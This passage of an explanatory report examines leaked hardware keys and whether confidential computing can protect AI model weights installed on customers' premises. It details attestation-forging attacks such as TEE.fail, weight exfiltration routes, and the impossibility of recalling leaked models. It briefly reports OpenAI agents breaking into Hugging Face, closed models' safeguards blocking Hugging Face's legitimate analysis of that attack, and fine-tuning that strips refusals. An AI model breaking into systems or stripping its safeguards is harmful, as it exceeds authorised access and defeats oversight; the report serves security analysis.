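Sony's design was better in one respect, because its decryption keys alone did not let anyone forge a program. On the Siemens controllers, the material that decrypts the firmware is also enough to encrypt a modified version. MITRE warns that when a fixed root of trust fails in this way, owners may have to replace the devices with corrected ones. A games company can leave compromised consoles in use, but a factory or power station may not be able to accept the risk of running compromised controllers.

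### Leaked keys in PC firmware

Two leaks that affected PCs differed mainly in where the machine stored the key it trusted.

In 2023 a ransomware group published files it had stolen from the computer maker MSI. Matrosov and Pagani's firm, Binarly, found that they included signing keys for Intel's Boot Guard, for more than a hundred MSI models. Boot Guard relies on a fingerprint of the key burnt into the hardware, so an affected PC will accept firmware signed with the leaked key for as long as the PC works. No update can fix this, although most owners would gladly install one, unlike PlayStation 3 owners who wanted to run unauthorised software. An attacker still has to get altered firmware onto the PC, which MSI can make harder, but Boot Guard is meant to catch altered firmware that is already there.

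In 2024 Binarly disclosed the other case, which it named PKfail and which involved the AMI key that had leaked in 2023. This was a platform key, the top key in Secure Boot's hierarchy. Anyone with its private half can change the lists of software that a PC accepts or refuses. AMI had supplied the key for testing and labelled it "DO NOT TRUST", and PC makers were supposed to replace it with their own before selling their machines. Several did not, so the same test key controlled Secure Boot on machines from competing companies.

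PC makers can repair PKfail because the platform key is in rewritable memory and is technically easy to replace. The new key is a verification key, so it doesn't have to be secret, and the operating system can keep working because it normally depends on other keys. Getting the repair to every machine is harder, because each maker has to prepare new firmware for each affected model, including old ones it may no longer support, and each owner has to install it. Until then, the PC still trusts the test key.

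### What a leaked key still opens

A maker can sometimes withdraw trust from a leaked key that millions of devices share. But it cannot make the key secret again, and anyone who has the key can still use it to open whatever it already unlocks.

Withdrawing trust from a leaked signing key may be enough. People can still sign with the PlayStation 3 keys or the AMI test key, but a device with corrected firmware will normally reject those signatures.

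A decryption key works without anyone's approval. Someone with an old Blu-ray disc and the right device keys can decrypt the film on a computer unknown to AACS LA, the licensor. AACS LA can protect new films with different keys, but it cannot change the old disc.

The leak can also expose material that an attacker recorded years earlier. Suppose that in 2005 an attacker recorded an HDCP handshake and the encrypted video that followed. After the master key was published in September 2010, he could have used it to calculate the session key and decrypt the recording. A later switch to HDCP 2 would have protected new video on that cable, but not the copy he already had.

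Naor and colleagues discuss a similar danger in broadcast encryption. Someone the sender has shut out can store the encrypted messages and read them all if he later obtains a valid key. They propose treating every unissued key as revoked, so that a newly issued key opens only later messages. This could suit a private broadcast, but not a film on disc, because people who buy a new player expect it to play the discs they already own.

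## Can hardware keys protect model weights installed on customers' machines?

An AI developer that installs a model on a customer's premises has much the same problem as a studio that sells films on disc. The valuable part of the model is its weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights can run the model with ordinary software and enough hardware. The developer can encrypt the weights for delivery, but the customer's machine has to decrypt them to run the model.

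Developers often avoid the problem by keeping the weights on servers they control and letting customers use the model over the internet. That doesn't suit a bank or government agency whose data must stay on site.

### Gemini in the customer's building

In *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises*, Shirodkar (2025) announced that Google would offer its Gemini models to such customers. The models run on Google Distributed Cloud, a system installed on the customer's own site that ranges from one server to hundreds of racks. Until then, Shirodkar wrote, these organisations could use only open-source models. One version of the system is air-gapped, meaning it has no link to outside networks, and Google says it is authorised for the US government's Secret and Top Secret work.

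CIO Dive later reported that Google's business customers could use Gemini this way. In April 2026, Buck's *NVIDIA and Google Cloud Collaborate to Advance Agentic and Physical AI* still described Gemini on NVIDIA's Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra chips as a preview.

The companies mostly promise to protect the customer's secrets. According to Buck, the hardware keeps prompts and training data encrypted so that even the machines' operators can't see them. NVIDIA also claimed in 2025 that model owners could protect Gemini against unauthorised access or tampering. Google did not explain in its announcement how it encrypts the weights or who holds the key, so its arrangements may differ from the general method below.

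Phones also carry proprietary models, though much smaller ones, such as Google's Gemini Nano and the on-device model behind Apple Intelligence. Millions of people own a phone that holds a copy, and any of them can take the phone apart at home.

### How a machine obtains the decryption key

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is using it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's version, which protects a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others. As on the PlayStation 3, a hypervisor supervises the system. Normally it can read everything in a virtual machine's memory, but SEV-SNP prevents this with the help of a small secure processor on the same chip.

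A developer could use this system to deliver a model as follows:

1. The chip's maker burns a different secret into the fuses of each chip.
2. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the customer, but keeps the decryption key on its own server.
3. The customer's machine starts a virtual machine with the developer's program in it. The secure processor calculates a hash of the program and creates a new random key, which the chip uses to encrypt the virtual machine's memory.
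4. The program creates a key pair and requests an attestation, a signed statement by the chip about what it is and which software it runs. The attestation includes the program's hash, the firmware version and a fingerprint of the program's new public key. The chip derives its signing key from the secret in the fuses.
5. The developer's server checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the hash with that of the approved program. If everything matches, the server encrypts the decryption key so that only this program can read it, and sends it.
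6. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.

If a customer altered the program to save the weights to a disk, the program's hash would change and the server would withhold the key. But Asad and colleagues point out that an attestation shows which code the machine loaded, not whether that code is correct. If the approved program contained an error like the one in the PlayStation 3's lv2ldr, an attacker might extract the weights without breaking the chip's protection.

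Large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the weights must also travel from the main processor to the GPU. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes* describe a staging area through which the data passes encrypted. The GPU produces its own attestation, which NVIDIA says proves that the hardware is genuine and runs NVIDIA's firmware.

Outsiders can check only part of NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing technology. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) relies on informed speculation about components its experiments could not reach. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a conference presentation on the same technology, calls it a major step forward but reports that NVIDIA encrypts the content of some messages to the GPU while leaving information about the message queue readable.

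### Which secrets do the machines share?

The table uses AMD's system as an example:

| Secret | Shared by | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| secret in the fuses | one chip | sign false attestations for any firmware version |
| attestation signing key | one chip with one firmware version | sign false attestations for that version |
| memory key | one virtual machine, until it stops | decrypt that virtual machine's memory |
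| firmware decryption key in the boot ROM | all chips of a design | read AMD's encrypted firmware |
| AMD's root signing key | whole product lines | certify false chips as genuine |
| decryption key for the weights | as many customers as the developer chooses | decrypt the delivered file |
| weights | every installation of the model | run the model anywhere |

The schemes in the top three rows use separate keys. This is an improvement on the graphics cards from which segher and Wanda took HDCP keys in 2010, where one chip's secrets opened every similar card. But the developer uses the separate keys to deliver the same weights to every customer, so an attacker needs to succeed against only one customer's copy, even if the developer encrypts each copy differently.

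### Telling old firmware from new

Sony could not block old versions of lv0 on the PlayStation 3. AMD tried to avoid that problem by tying the attestation key to the firmware version.

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain that the boot ROM takes the secret from the fuses and hashes it repeatedly before passing the result to the firmware. Version numbers go up to 255, and the number of hashes is 255 minus the firmware's version number. Version 7 therefore receives the secret after 248 hashes, and version 6 receives it after 249. Anyone with version 7's value can hash it once to get version 6's, but nobody can practically reverse the hash to get version 7's value from version 6's.

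An attacker who finds a flaw in version 6 and steals every secret available to it can sign attestations for version 6 but not for version 7. The developer's server can require version 7 or later and withhold the key from any customer who refuses the update.

This works only as long as only the boot ROM can access the original secret. Shen and Qin extracted it from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using software alone. With that secret, an attacker can calculate the key for every firmware version, including ones AMD has not yet written.

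AMD's reply shows that a chip maker and a remote developer can view the same flaw differently. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes the route into the secure processor as an old attack that firmware had blocked since 2021. When Shen and Qin reported the extraction of the secret in April 2026, AMD replied that it saw no need to act because the extraction depended on that earlier attack.

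An honest owner with current firmware has some protection. But the boot ROM in these chips cannot be changed and will still start the old firmware, so an owner who wants the secret can go back to a vulnerable version, extract the secret, and then claim to be running the latest version. A developer's server could not detect this, so the developer would have to refuse all Milan chips or accept only those whose owners it trusted. Shen and Qin demonstrated the complete attack only on Milan, so later generations may not have this weakness.

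### Three physical attacks in 2025

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that placed a small device between a server's processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reported that WireTap, by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, broke the attestation of Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs. KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, which used a module costing less than €50. TEE.fail extended the attacks to DDR5, the newer type of server memory (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026).

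| Attack | Stated cost | Affected products | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | under $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | a key that signs attestations |
| Battering RAM | under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | protected data |
| TEE.fail | under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA Confidential Computing through its reliance on Intel | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from a protected AMD virtual machine |

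According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), WireTap and Battering RAM applied to third-generation Xeon processors, and TEE.fail applied to the fourth and fifth generations and to Xeon 6. Chuang and colleagues also attacked AMD's Zen 5, the newest generation they could buy.

The attacks exploited a trade-off in how servers encrypt memory. If a program writes the same data to the same address twice, the encrypted result is the same, so an observer can recognise repeated values without the memory key. Intel's early SGX avoided this, but it encrypted only a few hundred megabytes. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025), using early SGX's stronger method on a server would slow it down badly, because a server may have terabytes to encrypt.

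Like the PlayStation 3 break, TEE.fail used an ECDSA nonce to calculate a signing key. Intel's attestation software had not repeated the nonce the way Sony's software had, but the researchers were able to use the encrypted memory to recover the nonce behind a single signature.

The parts were cheap. Chuang and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of equipment but say hobbyists can now build it from second-hand parts. One version fits in a 17-inch briefcase, according to Goodin. An attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which a dishonest owner already has.

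### What an attestation key is worth

With an Intel attestation key, Chuang and colleagues could take any program running in ordinary memory and sign a statement that it was running under Intel's protection. The key came from a machine with Intel's best status, "UpToDate". A server that releases decryption keys based on attestations would accept the statement and send the key for the weights to a program that could save the decrypted weights to disk.

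The same team passed NVIDIA's check with an attestation from somebody else's GPU. NVIDIA's attestations did not specify which virtual machine was using the GPU, so the team could present another machine's attestation as its own. It demonstrated this on a notebook program and a chat interface for a language model, neither of which had the protection that the attestation indicated. The team did not report stealing a commercial developer's weights.

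Encrypted memory may also leak a model more directly. The blog Unmitigated Risk lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights by observing patterns in encrypted memory. Asad and colleagues say newer AMD chips can hide those patterns from the hypervisor, but TEE.fail made them visible again to someone with access to the memory itself. Reconstructing a very large model this way would probably take far more work than tricking a server into releasing its key.

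The attack on Secret Network, a blockchain service, is the closest parallel to stolen weights. Every machine that checked the network's transactions held the same master key in protected memory, although each machine protected it with its own hardware secrets. The researchers extracted a private key from one machine's protected memory and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network.

### The makers' replies

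None of the makers disputed the results. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations because physical attacks lie outside the scope of SEV-SNP. Intel said the same of its own products, and its spokesman told Goodin that full protection against such attacks would significantly raise the cost of owning the machines. NVIDIA said that physical controls and technologies such as Intel's TDX, used together, reduced the risk to its GPUs.

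Goodin quoted NVIDIA marketing that claimed its technology protected against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and found more than a dozen other organisations making similarly misleading statements.

Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for the use the makers had in mind. A company that rents a server from a large cloud provider wants protection from the provider's software and from other customers, and it can rely on the provider's guards to keep strangers away from the hardware. According to Asad and colleagues, the design assumes that the host's software can't be trusted but that whoever physically has the machine can.

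When model weights are installed on a customer's premises, the customer has physical possession of the machine. The developer must then rely on the customer, the one party the hardware makers tell it to trust. As with HDCP, the customer may also be the party the developer most needs to guard against.

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors, so the attacks will work for as long as people use those processors.

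### Refusing a chip afterwards

A developer can still recover more control after a leak than Sony or the HDCP licensor could. An extracted attestation key normally identifies one chip, and the developer controls the server that accepts or rejects that chip. The developer can block the chip within minutes, without updating anyone's machine or asking the owner's permission. If the program never stores the decryption key, the machine must also request it again after every restart. The developer therefore meets the first three of the four conditions for revocation for anything it has not yet delivered.

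The server can refuse a compromised chip only if its operator knows which chip to block. If a thief uses a stolen key without revealing the theft, the server logs what looks like a normal request from an approved machine.

The developer can make false attestations harder to use by accepting attestations only from chips on a list. Chuang and colleagues recommend either such lists or checks that a machine is in a secure location, which is the idea behind *Proof of Cloud* (2025). Secret Network adopted a list of known machines and stopped admitting new ones. A list would suit a developer that delivers to customers' premises, because the supplier can record which chips it sent to which building. Someone who extracted a key from a second-hand server would then gain nothing, since that server is not on the list. However, the customer has a listed machine and could still attack it.

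Air-gapped machines cannot contact the developer's server, so something inside the customer's building has to release the key. To refuse a chip there, the developer would need to visit or rely on the customer to install a new list of which chips to trust. The developer therefore has the least control over these sites, although they are some of the best guarded.

All these measures protect only later deliveries. The developer can withhold its next model from the compromised machine, much as AACS LA can shut a player out of new Blu-ray discs. But a thief who has already decrypted the weights can keep using them, because the decrypted copy needs no key, attestation or particular brand of chip.

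### The case for using it anyway

Confidential computing stops the easiest thefts, in which an administrator, or an intruder with a stolen administrator password, copies the weights from memory without entering the building. When it is in use, a remote intruder normally has to find a flaw in the protected program or the chip, or recruit someone who can open the server.

Asad and colleagues argue that this differs in kind from background checks and access rules, which depend on the people who apply them, because the hardware enforces its limits on every memory access. They write that the system "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one", namely AMD. Shen and Qin's results show the risk of concentrating trust in AMD, but a developer that didn't use the system would still have to trust AMD's processors, along with everyone who had administrator access.

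The stated cost of $1,000 understates how hard a theft would be, because it covers only parts and not the skill, the time or the risk of being caught beside an open server. But the TEE.fail researchers released their schematics, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, so the next attacker needs less skill than they did. HD Moore, a security researcher whom Goodin interviewed, called the technology a "Band-Aid or hardening mechanism" over a very difficult problem.

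How well hardware keys protect model weights depends largely on who has the machines. Sony sold its consoles to millions of strangers, whereas an AI developer might have a few hundred known customers, each with a contract, a reputation and locked server rooms. Most of these customers have little reason to steal a model they already pay to use. In their hands, the hardware mainly protects the weights from a dishonest employee or an outside intruder, and it probably does that fairly well.

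Hardware keys are a much weaker safeguard against a customer that wants the weights and has time to extract them. A government could order its own technicians to open the server, and Goodin notes that even a reputable cloud provider might have to obey such an order. Phones, like the PlayStation 3, are in their owners' hands rather than in a guarded server room, so a developer that puts a model on millions of them should expect somebody to extract it.

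## Can model weights be recalled once many machines hold them?

A leaked key is useful only while other devices accept it. A program signed with a leaked PlayStation 3 key needs a console that accepts the signature, and a key calculated from the HDCP master key needs a player or television that accepts it. Sony and the HDCP licensor could therefore try to change those devices, even if they couldn't reach all of them.

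Unencrypted weights work without any other device having to accept them. To run a language model, ordinary software loads the weights into memory, turns the user's text into numbers, and combines the two by multiplication and addition to predict the next piece of text, then repeats the process for each later piece. The software does not have to check a signature or contact the developer. A developer could supply a program that requests a server's permission before starting, but a user could load the same weights with different software.

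Weights therefore fail the first of the four conditions for revocation. The developer cannot change the part that uses the secret, because that part is an ordinary computer owned by whoever has the copy.

Leaked Blu-ray keys also work on any computer, but AACS LA can encrypt the next film with different keys. Model weights are more like a decrypted film, because changing the keys doesn't affect copies that people already have.

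Many users want this independence from the developer. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. When Hugging Face analysed the attack, the safeguards of advanced closed models blocked some of the work, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hugging Face turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its weights. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company ran the model on its own machines, so no data about the attack left them. The developer of GLM 5.2 did not have to take part and could not have prevented this use.

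### What does size change?

The HDCP master key consists of 1,600 numbers of 7 bytes each, or 11,200 bytes, and fitted easily into one Pastebin post. Model weights are much larger: the biggest of the 15 releases in Hugging Face's *Four weeks of open weights* (2026) has 952 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). A slightly larger model, with 1.05 trillion parameters at one byte each, takes up about 1.05 terabytes. That is about 94 million times the size of the HDCP key, but a fast connection can still transfer it in an afternoon.

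| What someone copies | Size | Time at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| HDCP master key | 11,200 bytes | less than a thousandth of a second |
| model with 7 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 14 gigabytes | about 2 minutes |
| model with 65 billion parameters, 2 bytes each | 130 gigabytes | about 17 minutes |
| model with 1.05 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1.05 terabytes | about 2.3 hours |

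The largest model would take about 23 hours to send at 100 megabits a second, a common home connection speed. It would also fit on a portable drive. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) argues that thieves can compress weights before sending them, so these times overstate how long a theft would take.

Size does reduce casual copying. The metldr key was short enough for whoever ran Sony's advertising account to repost it by accident, which won't happen with a terabyte of weights. Most people who want a large model also depend on a website to store it and expensive hardware to run it, so the developer can ask the companies that provide these for help. Size may also help a developer notice a theft before the weights leak, because a terabyte is harder to hide in a data centre's outgoing traffic than a short key.

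Size has not kept open-weight models from spreading widely. Hugging Face counted 4.3 million downloads of 15 releases in 30 days on the developers' own pages alone. Smaller models may account for most of that total, and one user may download a model repeatedly, so the figure does not show how many people have copies. Still, a developer that wanted to recall every copy would have no list of who had them.

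### The LLaMA leak of March 2023

Meta lost control of the weights of its language model LLaMA in early 2023. On 24 February, it offered the model to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use it commercially. CyberScoop reported that Meta intended to approve applicants case by case. The model came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. A week after the announcement, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan.

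The link used BitTorrent, a file-sharing method with no central server. Everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it on to others, and the download keeps working as long as the participants have all the pieces between them. A link to a terabyte of weights can fit in a text message because it needs little more than a 20-byte hash, which the software uses to find participants and check that the data is correct.

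Users soon also put LLaMA on GitHub and Hugging Face. One proposed adding the BitTorrent link to Meta's GitHub page for the model.

Meta began sending takedown requests, as Vice reported at the time. In a notice dated 20 March, Meta (2023) asked GitHub to remove a repository, or project folder, that Meta alleged hosted LLaMA or helped people download it. Other users had already copied the repository hundreds of times. Meta's agent said that most or all of the copies also infringed Meta's rights, so GitHub disabled the entire group of 403 repositories.

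The affected user filed a counter-notice, arguing that copyright did not protect the material. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site restores material 10 to 14 days after a counter-notice unless the copyright owner sues first. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* reports that GitHub restored the material and that Meta does not appear to have taken further legal action. The dispute therefore produced no ruling on whether copyright covers weights, which a computer calculates during training.

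Even a ruling in Meta's favour would not have recovered the model. A website can remove a file after receiving a takedown notice, but people who have already downloaded the file can keep it, and BitTorrent has no operator to receive a notice. Similarly, the injunction against Hotz did not apply to strangers who had copies of Sony's keys.

The leak is an imperfect test of what a determined developer could do, because Meta had already meant to share LLaMA with many researchers and later released versions of the model under a licence that allowed wider use. A company with more to lose might have sued, but it would first have had to identify the people sharing the file, many of whom were anonymous and could have been in any country.

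### Withdrawing a model after release

In 2024, Microsoft researchers released the weights of a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted them from the company's own page a few hours later because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

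OpenAI had this problem in mind when it delayed an open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI will debut an open-weight LLM soon* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Aidan Clark as writing, "This one can't be deprecated." A company can deprecate, or retire, a model on its own servers by switching it off.

The NTIA, a US federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications, came to the same conclusion in its *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024). The report's *Public Safety* chapter says that a release of weights "cannot feasibly be reversed". Its *Background* chapter explains that a developer cannot withdraw access to a released model or moderate what people do with it. Sites such as Hugging Face can remove the weights, but people who have them can share them in other ways. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how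 governments regulate open-weight models, also concludes that nobody can recall them after release.

Developers cannot rely on restrictions inside the weights either. They often train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train it further to remove the refusals. The NTIA cites an experiment that removed them from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 while preserving the model's performance.

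The NTIA points out that researchers mostly study models after their release, so evidence that would justify holding a model back may arrive too late. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, therefore emphasises work before release. Its researchers say two of the most important techniques are choosing training data carefully, to reduce the risk from the model, and giving auditors full access to the model, to measure the risk that remains.

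CBS News reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter in July 2026 asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to those their attackers use. Hugging Face's investigation supports that argument, though it doesn't make a mistaken release any easier to undo.

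### Did anyone steal weights in 2025 or 2026?

None of the best-known incidents at AI companies in 2026 is a confirmed theft of weights. Reports often use "leak" for different kinds of loss.

In March, Anthropic accidentally exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents, including draft announcements of a model called Claude Mythos, but not the model itself. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) attributes the leak to a default setting that made uploaded files public.

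A month later, a group of users reportedly gained access to Mythos by guessing where it was located (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Despite the word "leaked" in the headline, using a model without authorisation is different from possessing its weights. The developer can cut off people who use the model on its servers, but not those who run a copy elsewhere.

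In May, the French developer Mistral confirmed that hackers had compromised a system it used to manage code. The hackers offered about five gigabytes of source code from 450 repositories for $25,000, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. They described it as code for training and running models and did not mention weights. Five gigabytes could hold a small model but not one with hundreds of billions of parameters. Mistral said the attack had not affected its core code or research systems.

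Similar code was on sale again in September. Mistral denied a second breach, and *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) noted that the code closely resembled the files from May. If it was the same code, Mistral had fixed the security flaw but could not stop people from selling the files.

In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room. The charge concerns intercepting conversations, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or copied weights.

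None of these cases involves model weights, but that is only weak evidence that weight thefts are rare. A thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may not notice, and a developer that does notice may not announce it. A government that stole a model would have good reason to use it in secret.

### Can websites and cloud providers refuse a leaked model?

Websites can make a leaked model harder to find. In a comment that the NTIA quotes, GitHub argued that even material on the public internet is obscure by default and becomes widely available only when platforms help people discover it. If the main sites delete every copy they find, many casual users will never look further, and companies with lawyers will probably avoid the model too.

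The NTIA expects takedown requests to work better against large or heavily used models, because people are more likely to run those in commercial data centres. A cloud provider could forbid customers to run a stolen model and close the accounts of those who did.

The cloud provider would first have to recognise the stolen weights. It could compare the hashes of customers' files with the hash of the stolen file, but changing a single parameter changes the hash without noticeably affecting the model. A customer can also encrypt the file before uploading it, or rent a server with confidential computing, which can keep the weights secret from the provider while the model runs.

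When hosts and providers refuse to carry a leaked model, fewer people use it, and they do so less openly. But existing copies still work, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it without a host or provider.

### The hardware a large model needs

*Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to AI systems, emphasises that someone who has a model's weights may still be unable to use them. A model normally has to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. A server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips has about 1.13 terabytes of this memory, just enough to hold the example model of 1.05 terabytes and leave a little space for the calculations. Few individuals own such a server.

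Users can reduce the requirement by storing each parameter less precisely. At half a byte each, the same model needs about 525 gigabytes, usually with some loss of quality. They can also keep part of the model in a computer's ordinary memory, though each answer then takes much longer. A model with 7 billion parameters at half a byte each needs only 3.5 gigabytes, which a laptop can handle.

In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee argues that a country such as Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices, unless the model offered something customers can't get elsewhere. The argument seems sound for a commercial service, but a thief who wants the model for private use may need only one server.

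Scarce hardware therefore restricts who can run a large model and how many people they can serve. For weights, this limit probably matters more than any court order. But it depends on the price of chips, which the developer doesn't control, and it weakens as powerful machines become cheaper. It restricts governments and large criminal groups least, because they can afford the equipment.

### What a watermark can reveal

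A watermark is a hidden pattern that identifies a copy. A developer that installs a model for several hundred customers could watermark each customer's copy by making its weights slightly different, much as AACS gives different players slightly different versions of a film.

For example, the developer could choose 10,000 parameters and raise or lower each by a tiny amount, following a secret random pattern for each customer. If a copy appeared online, the developer would subtract the original weights from it and compare the differences with each customer's pattern. The pattern of the customer whose copy leaked should match at nearly all 10,000 places, while another customer's would match at about 5,000 by chance.

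The pattern could survive some damage. If further training left only 6,000 places matching, that would still be far more than chance could plausibly explain. But storing the parameters less precisely might erase very small changes, and larger changes could make the model worse. Two customers could also compare their copies, see where they differed, and mix the patterns, which is the weakness critics saw in AACS.

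A watermark gives customers a reason to guard their copies, because if a copy leaks, the developer can refuse to supply that customer with the next model or sue for breach of contract. But the customer may be the victim of a theft, and the watermark does not identify the thief. It also doesn't help if someone copies the unmarked original from the developer. Even if the developer traces the leak, the leaked copy still works.

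### Do better models make old weights harmless?

Leaked weights lose some of their value as other models improve. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind the leading closed ones. The Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight Kimi K3 still trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but outperforms some closed models in certain categories, according to CBS News. If the gap stays this short, someone who stole the best closed model would have an advantage over users of open models for only a few months.

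Leaked weights do limited commercial damage because customers move on to newer models. A competitor gains little from an outdated model, and the original developer can sell a better one. By contrast, people with Sony's leaked keys could go on copying new games for years.

It offers much less protection against misuse. The stolen model loses its advantage because everyone else gets models with similar abilities, and nobody can recall those models either. The four-month figure is also a general estimate, and open models might take much longer to match a particular dangerous ability of a closed model.

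A leaked model keeps its abilities after better models are released. If it could write convincing fraudulent emails when it leaked, it can still write them now. Defences may improve, however. Software companies can use newer models to find and fix the flaws that the old one could exploit, though this only protects customers who install the fixes. Where defences don't improve, the old model remains about as dangerous as it was when it leaked.

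People with the weights can also improve the model by training it on new material. The NTIA notes that this usually takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, so a leaked model may be more capable a year later than on the day it leaked.
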